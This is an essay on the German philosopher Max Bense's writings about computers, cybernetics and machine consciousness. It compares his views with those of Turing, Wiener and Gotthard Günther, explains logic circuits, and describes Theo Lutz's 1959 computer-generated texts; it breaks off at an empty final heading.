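# Max Bense on Thinking Machines, Consciousness and the Limits of Machine Intelligence

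## Max Bense and the question of thinking machines in the 1950s

Max Bense (1910–1990) was a German philosopher who wrote about mathematics, physics, technology, art and signs, and taught for most of his career at the technical university in Stuttgart. From 1951 he also wrote about the large electronic computers that had appeared since the war. People sometimes called them *Denkmaschinen*, thinking machines, and Bense used the word too, though he thought it perhaps exaggerated a little. He wanted to know which parts of thinking these machines took over, and what that left for the people who lived with them. He approached the question from his own philosophical position, existential rationalism, in a country whose public culture mostly distrusted technology.

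Bense spent his early childhood in Strasbourg, went to school in Cologne and studied mathematics, physics, geology and philosophy at the University of Bonn. In *Max Bense's Informational and Semiotical Aesthetics*, Elisabeth Walther, his colleague and later wife, dates his doctorate to December 1937. His thesis was on quantum mechanics. He did not go on to an academic post. In Universität Stuttgart's *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* (2000), a volume of memorial speeches, Günter Pritschow, then rector in Stuttgart, explains that the next qualification required half a year at a Nazi party training college and that Bense was unwilling to go. He worked instead as an industrial physicist and, from 1942, at an institute for medical electronics. After the war he ran the administration of the University of Jena and qualified there as a lecturer. In 1948 he left the Soviet zone without a job to go to,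 shortly after giving a public lecture against the theses of a Soviet philosopher.

Stuttgart made Bense a visiting professor in 1949 and an associate professor in the winter of 1950–51. According to Pritschow, the senate wanted a Protestant Swabian who had not been a Nazi. Bense met the Swabian condition only after a physicist pointed out that Strasbourg had once belonged to the Duchy of Swabia. He also taught at the Ulm School of Design, a new college for industrial design and mass communication. According to Leopold (2022), in *On the relationships between philosophy of technology, cybernetics, and aesthetics*, its founding director, Max Bill, hired him in 1953. Bense became head of its Information Department, which trained writers for press, radio, film and television, and stayed at the school until 1958. *Max Bense and the Information Aesthetics*, by David Oswald, adds that he taught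 philosophy and logic to students from every department, many of whom had no school-leaving certificate, and that some evidently found the lectures too hard. In both Stuttgart and Ulm, his students were largely future engineers, architects and designers.

### Computers, cybernetics and Turing's test

The ENIAC, which its builders at the University of Pennsylvania showed to the press in February 1946, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes to calculate, where earlier machines had used gears or relays. In June 1948 engineers in Manchester ran the first program held in a computer's own electronic memory. The same machine could now do ballistics or symbolic logic, depending on the program loaded into it.

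In the same year the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to the publisher's description of *Mode und Methode* (Aumann, 2009), a history of cybernetics in West Germany, what mattered most to Wiener was that the same processes run in organisms and machines. The central process is feedback, in which a system returns part of its output to its input and corrects itself by the difference between the two. In a heating thermostat, for example, a piece of wax expands and closes the valve as the room warms, then shrinks and opens it again as the room cools. Wiener thought that a hand reaching for a pencil works the same way, with the eye and the muscles signalling how far the hand still has to go.

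Hans-Christian von Herrmann's *Einführung* traces cybernetics to a paper of January 1943 in which Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed feedback as a category for the science of behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow were then trying to build a device to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. If feedback, a loop of measurement and correction, is enough for purposeful behaviour, purpose no longer separates animals from machines.

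The philosopher Peter Janich, whose criticism Oswald reports, objected to this step. He argued that the "thermal sensor" in a thermostat is wax that changes shape. It senses nothing, has no goal and passes on no information, and an engineer can describe the whole mechanism in physical terms without words borrowed from the mind. Janich held that "information" and "communication" are words about conscious people and apply to devices only as metaphors. He thought comparing organisms and automata was a useful way of building models, but he objected to treating the model as the only explanation. The criticism also applies to Bense, who took over Wiener's vocabulary and wrote of machines that communicate and inform.

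Alan Turing came at the matter from another side. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which appeared in the journal *Mind* in October 1950, the British mathematician called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and put a game in its place:

1. An interrogator sits alone and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room.
2. The interrogator has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead, the woman tries to help.
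3. A machine takes the man's part.
4. The new question is whether the interrogator now goes wrong as often as before.

Later accounts usually simplify the game to a machine and a human being, with the interrogator guessing which is which. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can judge only the answers, not voice or appearance. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

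Turing also considered the objection that a machine might answer well and feel nothing. He replied that, taken strictly, this objection means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same holds for other people. In ordinary life we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks, and Turing saw no reason to ask more of a machine. His test therefore assesses only performance in conversation, not inner experience.

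Bense's interest differed from Turing's. Like Wiener, he looked at single functions such as memory and asked how a machine comes to perform them, and he kept consciousness and the self in the discussion. This comparison with Turing is an interpreter's and is not based on any reply by Bense to Turing's 1950 paper.

### Existential rationalism

In February 1950, Bense marked the 300th anniversary of René Descartes's death with a newspaper essay, *Der neue Rationalismus* (Bense, 1950). A year later he wrote a short *Manifesto of Existential Rationalism*, which also opens with Descartes. In Leopold's translation of the opening, Bense refers to Descartes's method and "less to his results". He finds two movements of thought in that method: a negative one, doubt, and a positive one, proof.

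Descartes began by rejecting every belief he could find a reason to question, including the evidence of the senses. He then tried to rebuild knowledge from the one certainty left, that whoever doubts must exist. His results included a proof of God's existence and the conclusion that the mind is separate from the body. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he also argued that no machine could ever arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Bense, an atheist, had no use for the proof of God. He kept Descartes's method but not its results, so he was not bound by Descartes's claim about machines either.

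Christoph Hubig's account in the Universität Stuttgart volume, which draws on the manifesto and Bense's other writings, explains most clearly how doubt and proof work together. Hubig, who then taught philosophy of technology at Stuttgart, matches proof with rationality and doubt with existence, meaning the life of a finite person who has to choose. Anyone who wants to prove something must first settle which objects, definitions and starting assumptions the proof will use. Within that domain everyone must accept the proof, but it cannot show that the domain was the right one to choose or that nothing lies outside it. Doubt begins at this limit, when a person aware of their own limits refuses to treat the result as a truth about everything.

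Geometry offers an example, though not one of Bense's. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But a triangle on a globe that runs from the north pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proof still holds for flat surfaces. Neither Euclidean nor spherical geometry determines which of the two a navigator ought to use.

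Bense regarded mathematics as a product of choice and decision, and Hubig concludes that it can never become the universal science it aims to be. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had hoped for such a science in the seventeenth century. Bense called this hope an ideology but kept the mathematics as an instrument. In the manifesto he described philosophy as a "method of escape", a never-ending coordination of doubt and proof. He meant an escape from any doctrine that uses power to stop people doubting, and he counted theologies among such doctrines.

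The existential half of the name owes much to the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who insisted that philosophy is bound to the existence of the person philosophising. In *Diskursive Unruhe*, a study of Bense's postwar years based on his unpublished papers, Bonitz (2024) ranks Kierkegaard among Bense's greatest influences. Bonitz quotes an interview in which Elisabeth Walther gave Bense's version of this idea, that the rational cannot be subtracted from the person who exists.

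With this position, Bense could welcome computers without concluding that they made the thinker superfluous. On this scheme, a mechanism can carry out a derivation within fixed rules, but choosing and doubting the rules is up to a living person. Applying the position to computers is an inference, since Hubig's account is about mathematics. One could object that a second program might choose the rules for the first. Bense could have answered that somebody then has to choose the second program's rules, but that shows only that a person is needed at the start, not at every later decision. The manifesto's pairing of doubt with existence looks more like a starting point than an argument for a person's continued involvement.

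### The hostility to technology in postwar West Germany

The literary historian Horst Thomé, also in the Universität Stuttgart volume, describes the late 1940s and 1950s as a time of restoration. Educated West Germans returned to traditions that the Nazis had not spoiled, or seemed not to have. One was Goethe, who was celebrated in the anniversary year 1949 for his inwardness and humanity. Another was the "Christian Occident", which had the advantage of linking the new republic to the West on conservative terms. Both traditions came from a pre-industrial world, and cultural critics used their values to argue against science, technology, the big city and economic materialism. Meanwhile, industrial productivity was making the country richer. In Thomé's view, Bense's demand that people organise technical progress consciously and deliberately addressed a sensitive issue of the time, perhaps the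 most sensitive.

Hubig is harsher on the humanists of those years, who separated culture, as the home of all values, from a merely technical civilisation with its supposed practical constraints. He holds that this separation had produced the technical and economic barbarism that the values were then supposed to cover up. Thomé and Hubig were speaking at a celebration of Bense's ninetieth birthday, and both tell the story largely from his side.

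Bonitz cites the sociologist Bettina Thiers, who finds critics of technology both on the right, in the circle of Carl Schmitt and Arnold Gehlen, and on the left, around Herbert Marcuse, Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. Around 1950, Bense wrote to Adorno and to Martin Heidegger, the most prominent German philosopher of the day, hoping to start a conversation. Both answered hesitantly, and the letters hardly touch on philosophy. Bense himself viewed technology positively. He saw the technical world as the reality people already live in, and asked what they must understand to live there.

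Frieder Nake, a pioneer of computer art who worked with Bense in Stuttgart, gives a different reason for Bense's liking for exact methods. Oswald reports that Nake sees it as a reaction to fascism, though Nake presents this as his own interpretation. On this reading, whatever tends towards meaning also tends towards emotion, and rulers can do as they like with people whom they have worked into an emotional state. This would explain why Bense could see calculation as a protection for the individual when others saw it as a threat.

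Bense had his own explanation for the unease about computers. Gunzenhäuser (1990), in *Max Bense*, quotes it from Bense's foreword to a French book on thinking machines by Louis Couffignal. Bense argued that people regard intellectual work as a human privilege and, like Blaise Pascal, as the basis of human dignity, so a machine that does some of this work seems to diminish the privilege and injure the dignity.

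*Max Bense* (1954), an essay in the American magazine *Partisan Review*, criticised Bense for reasons unrelated to nostalgia for Goethe. It agreed with him that religion and a crude naturalism had become the favourite programmes of intellectuals, but attacked his remedy. Bense wanted scholars and artists to join scientists, mathematicians and engineers "in the front rank of the age's planners". The essay argued that this brought back Plato's rule of the wise after Bense had rejected it. It also argued that the proposal clashed with technological thinking, which treats things as equivalent and replaceable and so gives no ground for an elite. The objection is serious, because Bense put so much weight on the doubting individual that he needed to say who may doubt the planners. He also faced opposition from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Günter Ropohl, a student who took part in the protests,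 recalls in the Universität Stuttgart volume that the Stuttgart senate voted unanimously in 1960 to make Bense a full professor, but the ministry refused because of his writings against religion. By Pritschow's dates, he was promoted in 1966.

### Bense's contacts with the debate

Bense read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1949, the year after it came out. Oswald attributes the book's appeal to three ideas: a single principle covers machines, animals and human beings without any need for God; mind arises from matter; and people can steer the world and therefore shape it. Oswald also sees domination in this last idea and, in hindsight, a technocratic belief that everything is feasible. Bense's own essay on cybernetics appeared in the March 1951 issue of the magazine *Merkur*, according to Monoskop's online bibliography *Max Bense*. In the mid-1950s he went on to the mathematical theory of communication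 by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, which measures the information in a message by how improbable its signs are.

Leopold reports that in 1955 Wiener lectured at Bense's invitation in Stuttgart and at the Ulm school, under the title "Artificial Grammars for Universally Applicable Languages". She connects the topic with Leibniz's plan to put processes into a formal language, which would make them programmable. Bense could be interested in such languages as tools and still reject the belief that one of them might capture everything.

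Couffignal, a leading French cybernetician, also taught in Stuttgart that year. In the Universität Stuttgart volume, Rul Gunzenhäuser, a student of Bense's who became a computer scientist, lists the courses that shaped his studies. They include "Cybernetics and 'Thinking Machines'", taught by Couffignal and Bense in 1955; information theory with the Austrian computer builder Heinz Zemanek in 1958; and a computer science course that Bense gave with Theo Lutz in 1959.

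## How computing machines take over operations of thought

Bense's 1951 essay in *Merkur*, "Kybernetik oder Die Metatechnik einer Maschine" (Cybernetics, or the Metatechnics of a Machine), describes how electrical equipment comes to do things that people had considered thinking. Leopold and Hartmann (2010) quote passages from Bense in *Unter die Haut der Welt* that let us reconstruct this process in four steps. First, logic and mathematics express part of thinking in a form with fixed rules. Second, engineers build devices that follow those rules. Third, the machines have functions that correspond to certain abilities of human consciousness, such as memory. Fourth, technology has then entered an area that people used to consider non-material, and Bense calls technology that goes this far metatechnics.

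### Logic turned into switches

According to Leopold, Bense traced the attempt to have machines carry out mathematical thinking back at least to Blaise Pascal, who built an adding machine in the 1640s. Leibniz then planned a formal language of signs with fixed rules for rearranging them. *Über die Maschine, Technik, Kybernetik*, a collection of notes on media theory, quotes the philosopher Sybille Krämer, who points out that such rules don't depend on what the signs mean. A clerk can add up a column of figures without knowing whether they stand for sheep or taxes, and so can a machine made of cogwheels.

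Bense described the second step in a 1949 letter, quoted by Hartmann, in which he tried to persuade Hans Paeschke, the editor of *Merkur*, to print the essay. He wrote that the ENIAC had 15,000 tubes and 320 kilometres of wire and weighed 30 tons. He also gave its room an edge length of 150 metres, which is about ten times too much. The newest machines, he explained, work on a yes-no principle. They use the rule, held by the Greek logician Chrysippus in the third century BC and by Bertrand Russell, that a proposition is either true or false. Bense wrote, with an exclamation mark, that engineers had turned logical principles into technical ones. Leopold finds the same idea in the essay.

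An electrical switch has two positions, so it can represent the two truth values of logic. Claude Shannon had worked out this correspondence in a 1938 paper on relay circuits, so Bense was describing established practice and asking what it meant.

A small circuit, which is not Bense's own example, illustrates the step. It has a battery, a lamp and two switches, A and B. A closed switch stands for a true proposition, and a lit lamp stands for a true result.

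- With the switches in series, one behind the other on the same wire, the lamp lights only if both are closed. This is "A and B".
- With the switches in parallel, each on its own branch, the lamp lights if at least one is closed. This is "A or B".

"Not" requires a contact that opens when current flows elsewhere in the circuit. An electromagnet can pull it open.

These parts are enough for a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. In binary notation each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 10 means one two and no ones, which is the number two. The half-adder has one lamp for the twos and one for the ones. The twos lamp hangs on A and B in series. The ones lamp hangs on A and B in parallel, followed by a contact that opens whenever current flows to the twos lamp. In logical form:

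twos = A and B

ones = (A or B) and not (A and B)

| A | B | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Closing both switches lights the twos lamp and leaves the ones lamp dark, which represents the binary sum 1 + 1 = 10. Engineers can add numbers of any length by linking such circuits so that each place also receives the carry from the place to its right.

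Bense's example was memory, which also needs a relay, a switch closed by an electromagnet. If the relay's contact also feeds current to the magnet, a short pulse closes the relay, which then stays closed until something interrupts the supply. The circuit now behaves differently than it did before the pulse and has stored one binary digit. Pairs of vacuum tubes do the same much faster.

### What the circuit shows about thinking

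Children learn to do addition in their heads. The half-adder carries it out as a series of logical steps built into an arrangement of wires, no part of which has to understand numbers, so getting the right sum takes no mind at the moment of adding. This supports a modest form of Bense's claim. In a phrase Hartmann quotes, Bense wrote of the machine-like reproduction of "certain" intellectual actions of our consciousness, and in the passage on memory he again wrote only of "certain" abilities.

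The wiring of a series circuit fixes a pattern of physical states, but somebody has to say what each state means. If a closed switch and a lit lamp stand for "true", the circuit computes "and". If they stand for "false", the circuit gives "false" only when both inputs are false, which is the rule for "or". A defender of the machine could reply that in a larger system, such as one that aims a gun, the surroundings fix the reading, because the wrong one would make the gun miss the aircraft. That reply has some force for machines that act on the world, but it does not help with a circuit that only lights a lamp.

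The circuit does not decide to add either, but piece by piece machines took over some decisions as well. Konrad Zuse, who designed computers in Germany from the 1930s, recalled that a single wire could represent the step of letting a calculation's result change the further course of the program. *Über die Maschine, Technik, Kybernetik* quotes him admitting that he had been rather afraid of taking this step. A computer with such a connection goes on to one operation or another depending on the result, so it is too simple to say that the machine calculates and the person decides.

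The half-adder shows that adding does not require awareness, but it is not evidence about whether a much larger arrangement of switches could be conscious. The fact that no single switch understands anything is a weak reason to conclude that a machine made of switches cannot, because no single nerve cell understands addition either. A relay corresponds to human memory only in part. It keeps a state and makes it available later, as people do when they remember, but people also recognise what comes back as something from their own past. The relay can do its job without such recognition.

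### Under the skin of the world

Leopold explains that Bense formed the word metatechnics on the pattern of metaphysics and metamathematics. The pattern is slightly misleading, because metamathematics is a theory about mathematics, with proofs as its objects, while Bense used metatechnics for both the new machines and the philosophy they require. He wanted a theory about technology and read Wiener's *Cybernetics* as its founding book. He also wrote that technology itself was changing into metatechnics as it moved into zones it had not been able to reach.

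Bense thought the line between the "so-called" material and non-material realms was blurring, because logicians, mathematicians and engineers had built the machines in constant collaboration and because the machines had functions like memory. The collaboration proves little, since building a suspension bridge also takes mathematics and nobody thinks the bridge does mathematics. The functions are better evidence, but the half-adder suggests that the claim should be put more carefully. Cogwheels or tubes could follow its rule for "and" equally well, so the rule is not itself made of copper. Engineers have found material arrangements that share the form of a logical rule, which is remarkable but does not make logic material.

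Bense wrote that cybernetics extends modern technology "under the skin of the world". In the passages Hartmann quotes, this means that the new technology enters the fine structure of things and uses intervals of time too short for human action and thought to exploit. A hammer or a steam engine, by contrast, works on objects that people can see and handle, at a pace they can follow. The ENIAC needed about a fifth of a thousandth of a second for an addition, which is too short a time for a person to do anything or even notice that it has passed.

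Hartmann adds that the work had also become invisible. An engineer could watch the older analogue computers calculate, but electronic machines represent numbers as voltage patterns, which no one can see. A radio set also works invisibly and in very short times, so these two features alone would not justify a new word. Computers were new because they carried out logical steps in those short times. Bense's argument depends on this qualification, although it is not in the quoted passages.

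When Bense wrote that computing machines take over operations of thought, he meant it as a gain, though another German writer of the time might have meant it as a warning. In Leopold's translation, he writes that man uses technology to create an environment "appropriate to his dual role as a natural and mental being". Older machines mostly served physical needs such as food, warmth and transport. Because Bense saw people as mental beings too, he could regard a technology that reaches into thinking as suited to them rather than as an invasion.

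Bense had trouble explaining this. German had no settled word for the computer, and in English a "computer" had until recently been a person employed to do calculations. He tried metaphors, including a telephone exchange with fine nerves. When the editors of *Merkur* evidently objected to his vocabulary, he answered that readers must accept a specialist's technical terms. He complained that people put up with anything from philologists and historians of ideas, but not from engineers. Hartmann sides with him, and the complaint about double standards is fair. But describing a machine as having nerves assumes that it is half alive, which would have to be argued.

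### The preface to *Denkmaschinen*

Bense had a better occasion to take up the subject in 1955, when Elisabeth Walther's translation of Louis Couffignal's *Les machines à penser* came out as *Denkmaschinen*. Couffignal directed the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris. According to Gunzenhäuser, his book moves from machines that add and write to machines that read and select, and then to universal computers. It also covers the mechanisation of logic and whether machines can think, and it proposes research tasks that artificial intelligence took up years later. The German edition's appendix contains Leibniz's text on reckoning with zero and one, the arithmetic that a half-adder performs.

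In his preface, Bense ranked the large mathematical machines above the atomic bomb as the decisive technical event of the age. West Germans were then rebuilding an economy based on conventional machinery, and Gunzenhäuser recalls widespread fear of atomic war. Bense argued that the computer had given technology a new field of tasks, "one would almost like to say: a new sense". Classical technology used mechanical ideas to build machines that produced energy and did work, whereas the new machines rest on the physics of electrons and serve mainly for communication and information. Bense saw this as a second industrial revolution that reached further into social and mental life than the first and brought technical civilisation to a new stage.

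Bense was ranking kinds of task, and by that measure his order makes sense. A bomb releases energy, as gunpowder does, but on a much larger scale. A computer also consumes energy (Bense's letter gives the ENIAC 150 kilowatts), but people don't run it to produce heat. Engineers judge an engine by how much work it gets out of its fuel, but they judge a computer by whether its answer is correct, and correctness is not a physical quantity like heat or force. Wiener had made this distinction in *Cybernetics*: "Information is information, not matter or energy". *Über die Maschine, Technik, Kybernetik* also cites Arnost Kolman, who told a conference in East Berlin in 1962 that he avoided the word "machine" for cybernetic equipment because its purpose was not to transform energy.

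The distinction applies better to functions than to objects. In a 1970 magazine text, reprinted in the Universität Stuttgart volume, Bense put the car in both classes. It produces energy and does work like any classical machine, but it also turns the data its driver supplies into movement. This second function makes it what he by then called transclassical, a term associated with the philosopher Gotthard Günther.

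Bense's ranking of the computing machine above the bomb looks much less secure by another measure. If the decisive event of an age is the one that could end it, the bomb comes first, and an argument about kinds of task does not address this. The two inventions were also linked, since the ENIAC's first large job, in the winter of 1945–46, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

### An injury to dignity

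The preface also contains Bense's remark, which appeals to Pascal, that computers seem to injure human privilege and dignity. The injury would be real only if human dignity depended on doing intellectual work and on being the only ones who do it, and if computers did that work rather than just producing its results.

Pascal offers little support for the view that computing machines injure human dignity. When he wrote in the *Pensées* that our whole dignity consists in thought, he meant a person's knowledge of being weak and mortal, which the universe that crushes the person lacks, and not skill in arithmetic. He had built a calculating machine himself, and he noted that its effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, though nothing about it suggests that it has a will. He evidently saw no threat to anyone's dignity in this. Those who felt injured in the 1950s had adopted his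 sentence but took "thought" to mean office work and calculation.

Bense keeps some distance from the feeling. In the sentence that Gunzenhäuser quotes, he reports that people "see" the privilege diminished and the dignity touched. Gunzenhäuser, a former student writing in a Festschrift, generously credits Bense with foreseeing a disquiet that became general only in the 1970s. Alan Turing had already discussed the same feeling in 1950. He suspected that it was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it, and he thought that they needed consolation more than refutation.

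Bense has just remarked that people call the machines thinking machines "perhaps with some exaggeration", yet in the same sentence he writes that they deserve the name "with some justice". The second remark may be only a courtesy, since a preface to a book called *Denkmaschinen* could hardly reject the title. But the two remarks are consistent if the machines perform only some of the operations of thought. A machine that adds, compares and stores does part of what people do when they think, so it has some claim to the name, but the name exaggerates if it suggests that the machine does everything that thinking involves. This reading agrees with the repeated "certain" in 1951. However, Bense does not say in these passages how many operations, or which ones, a machine would have to perform for the name to be accurate.

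### Functions and conversation

Turing's imitation game ignores a machine's construction entirely, which lets it measure the machine by how often the interrogator decides wrongly. Bense's question about single functions starts with the construction, so it also applies to machines that cannot converse. The half-adder, for example, could not answer any of the interrogator's questions, but it takes over a small operation of thought in Bense's sense.

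In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that illustrates the difference. It has a stored reply for every possible turn of a conversation of limited length. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long, but it would do well in Turing's game by looking up its replies. Block concluded that good conversation is not enough for intelligence. Anyone who asked Bense's question would see the trick at once, because the machine's only functions are storage and retrieval.

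Listing a machine's functions does not settle whether it thinks, even if it can remember, calculate, compare and choose its next step. Turing wanted to get rid of that question, but Bense's approach keeps it open and allows an answer by degrees, such as that a machine so far does only part of what thinking involves.

Bense and Turing are closer on memory than they look. An observer judges skill in Turing's game from outside. Bense called memory an ability of consciousness, but an observer can also establish the machine function he matched with it from outside, by putting something in and getting it back later.

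## Consciousness, the self and texts written by machine

Bense's *Automobile and Information* (1970), in which he classed the car as both a classical and a transclassical machine, is largely about the self. It first appeared in the Swiss magazine *DU*. The text is short and playful, and at one point Bense breaks off a line of thought because the car he is imagining has reached top speed. But it also makes an argument about how much of a mind a machine can have.

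### The driver and the car

Bense starts from the difference between having and being. A person has a car but is a self. He then reverses the relation and writes that the car "has a self but is not one". The self it has is its driver. This is partly a pun, since a car does not have the use of its driver in the way a driver has the use of a car. Apart from the pun, Bense claims that when a car moves, the self is in the driving seat and no part of the machinery takes its place.

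The claim also has a technical meaning, because the car translates data from its driver into movement. Without a driver, the engine may run, but the car has no data to translate. Other machines do not need a driver. A thermostat, for example, gets its data from the temperature of the room. The car therefore needs a self because of how it gets its data, and Bense would have needed a further argument to extend this need to every transclassical machine.

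Bense then describes how practice changes driving. Learners can think of nothing else, while practised drivers supply the same data without a thought as they talk tenderly to a girlfriend in the passenger seat about a flight to Madeira. He concludes that consciousness has in principle no location and that it is not a substance but a function, "as old William James once put it". James, the American psychologist, had argued in 1904 that the word "consciousness" names the function of knowing rather than a thing.

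Bense concludes more from the example than it supports. It shows that people can learn to do without attention what once took all their attention. But their attention has only moved to the conversation, and it returns at once if a child runs into the road. A function can also have a place without having any substance of its own, just as digestion happens in the gut.

Calling consciousness a function also raises the question of whether a car or a computer might one day perform that function itself. Bense does not address this. Different materials can often perform the same function, as cogwheels and vacuum tubes can both add. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued on such grounds that a mind does not have to be made of brain tissue.

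Bense writes that as driver and car grow used to each other, it is "almost as if" a new kind of existence had arisen, "the consciousness-like machine, the self-like automobile". He is cautious because the two also remain separate, a driving being and a thinking being. The car seems to have a consciousness because the driver has stopped noticing who supplies the data. Bense also keeps the two apart when he lists what they bring, pairing disturbances with fears, signals with impulses and noises with decisions. The second item in each pair belongs to the driver.

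At the end of the essay, Bense calls the car an immense reservoir of human knowledge. Countless findings and decisions about what was true or false went into it. He contrasts Leibniz's God, who needed only the word "Fiat" to create the world, with people, who needed a long chain of pleasure and pain, experience and disappointment to create the car. A driver who turns the wheel does not have to solve the problems of steering, because engineers solved them long ago. In this sense the car stores intelligence, and Bense adds that this stored intelligence makes it receptive to the driver's. Like a book, the car stores solutions that it did not find itself, but the car also applies them.

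### Günther's second machine

Gotthard Günther, a German philosopher who later worked at the University of Illinois, had used the car and its driver for a similar purpose eighteen years earlier. His *Die "zweite" Maschine*, a commentary for the 1952 German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, divides machines into two kinds. Classical machines copy the working arm, have moving parts and produce work. The "second" or transclassical machine would copy the brain and produce information. Günther counted the car as classical because the driver produces the information that steers it. For example, the rule is to go on green, but if the junction is still full of cars, the driver has to notice this and brake.

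Bense's essay mentions James and Leibniz but not Günther, although Bense's example is close to Günther's. Bense and Günther use the word "transclassical" differently. Bense applies it to any machine that processes data, so the car qualifies. Günther excluded even the calculating machines of 1952, because they only transformed information that people had given them. In his view, a machine would need consciousness to produce its own information, and no such machine existed yet.

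*Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (Günther, 1957) grew out of a lecture that Günther gave in Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56 and then to a cybernetics group at Bense's university. Günther quotes Bense's preface on computing machines and the atomic bomb and finds such judgements too conservative. He argues that European philosophy was wrong to divide reality into matter and mind, and that cybernetics had found a third part, which he calls information or the process of reflection. Wiener had remarked that information is not matter or energy, and Günther adds that it is not mind or subjectivity either.

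Günther derived this third part, the process of reflection, from what machines can model. People had always counted memory, learning and decision as belonging to the inner life. He argued that if engineers can build a working model of one of them, the part they have modelled was never purely inner and belongs to the process of reflection instead. This transfer can continue indefinitely without using up the subject, so machines can become more and more like minds without ever becoming minds.

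Günther took over an argument from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby to show that something always remains. The argument is that somebody may convince me that what I saw was an illusion or a dream, but no evidence could convince me that there was no "I" having the experience. Günther concluded from this that self-consciousness lies beyond all mechanisation. This does not follow, because the argument shows only that those who have self-consciousness cannot be convinced that they lack it. The same would be true of a self-conscious machine if engineers built one.

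The 1952 essay comes closer to a proof. Günther reasoned that to design a thinking machine, an engineer must describe its language in a higher-order language. He held that a language with the words "I", "you" and "self" is already of the highest order, so no language is left in which to design a machine that speaks it. This assumes that there is a highest language, whereas logicians usually allow a higher one above any given language. It also assumes that people can build only what they can describe completely. Günther applied the argument only to full self-consciousness. He left open whether engineers might one day produce simple consciousness, which he compared to the state of someone waking from chloroform, whose mind fills with contents again before the sense of being somebody returns.

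In the book, Bense wrote that a machine might have an analogy of consciousness. Theologians had regarded human consciousness as an analogy of God's, infinitely below it, and a machine's would stand in the same relation to ours. Such a machine would respond to meanings as well as causes, and people would feel compelled to call its behaviour conscious.

Günther thought all this required a logic with at least three values. He wrote I for the object, R for simple reflection on it, and D for a second reflection that takes in the contrast between the two. One of his new connectives chooses between the values of two propositions as follows:

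| Values to choose from | Value chosen |
|---|---|
| I and R | R |
| R and D | D |
| I and D | I |

The preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, whereas the classical "and" has a fixed preference for false, since one false part makes the whole false. Günther read the circle as a sign that thought no longer ranks below its object. The table is consistent, but it has to do with consciousness only once somebody gives its letters that meaning. An ordinary computer could work through the table by storing each letter as two binary digits.

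Bense and Günther agree that technology has entered territory people used to reserve for the mind, and that the machines of their day did not have a self. Bense's "almost as if" also resembles Günther's "analogy". But Günther needs an inner remainder that no machine can reach, and he tries to prove that it exists. If consciousness is a function, as Bense holds, it is hard to see what that remainder would be. Bense does not prove that a machine could never have a self; he only describes a machine that borrows its driver's self.

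Günther has found new readers among students of computer literature. In *Das Künstliche dichten*, Coppola (2025) reads Günther as convinced that machines can produce consciousness but not self-consciousness, because they cannot reflect on themselves. Coppola is right about self-consciousness but overstates Günther's position on consciousness. In the 1952 essay that Coppola quotes, Günther called the question of simple consciousness completely open.

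### Lutz's stochastic texts

In 1959 the Stuttgart student Theo Lutz had a computer write sentences and published a selection in Bense's magazine *augenblick*. Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, counts them as the first experiment in digital literature in German and the second in any language, after Christopher Strachey's computer-generated love letters in England. Bernhart, Krause and Hildenbrandt, in *Re-enactment of the "Stochastic Texts" by Theo Lutz*, date the program to July 1959. The original has since turned up and is now in the German Literature Archive in Marbach. In June 2022 Bernhart, Krause and a colleague repeated the experiment on another vacuum-tube computer.

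Lutz (1959), in *Stochastic texts*, explains the procedure. He used the university's Zuse Z22 and stored sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives from Franz Kafka's novel *The Castle*, among them "castle", "stranger", "village", "late" and "angry". The program had about fifty commands and worked like this:

1. The machine performs an arithmetic operation on a starting number and cuts some digits out of the result. These serve as a random number, and the process repeats whenever the program needs another.
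2. It adds a constant to the random number, which gives the place of a noun in its memory. The next memory cell holds a code for the noun's gender.
3. It picks "a", "every", "no" or "not every", each equally often, and chooses the German form that fits the gender.
4. It prints these words and "is", then picks and prints an adjective.
5. It picks a link to a second sentence: a full stop five times in eight, and "and", "or" or "therefore" once in eight each.

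The program starts again after the second sentence and runs until somebody turns it off. Four openings, sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives give 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 possible sentences. With four possible links, there are 4 × 1,024² = 4,194,304 possible pairs. The machine produced about fifty pairs, and Lutz printed thirty-five. In Helen MacCormac's translation, one pair reads "Not every look is near. No village is late." and another reads "Every stranger is near therefore no stranger is old."

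The second example shows that the program does not draw inferences. Being near implies nothing about age, and the machine printed "therefore" only because a random number selected it. The wiring of a half-adder carries out the rule for "and", whereas this program only prints the word on the teleprinter. The printed selection also states that every castle is free and, further down, that not every castle is free. The program does not detect the contradiction because it never compares a new sentence with an old one. The only rule of language it follows is grammatical gender.

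Lutz knew this and suggested an improvement. A table could give each pair of noun and adjective a probability, and the machine would print only pairs above a certain value. Another program could raise the values of pairs found "meaningful" and lower the others, so that the machine would have "learned" in a certain way (Lutz put both words in quotation marks). The text would be meaningful in relation to the table. Lutz does not explain how the machine would determine which sentences deserve a higher value. For the user, he wrote, what counts is how people interpret the machine's functions, which also holds for a circuit of switches and a lamp.

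### Natural and artificial poetry

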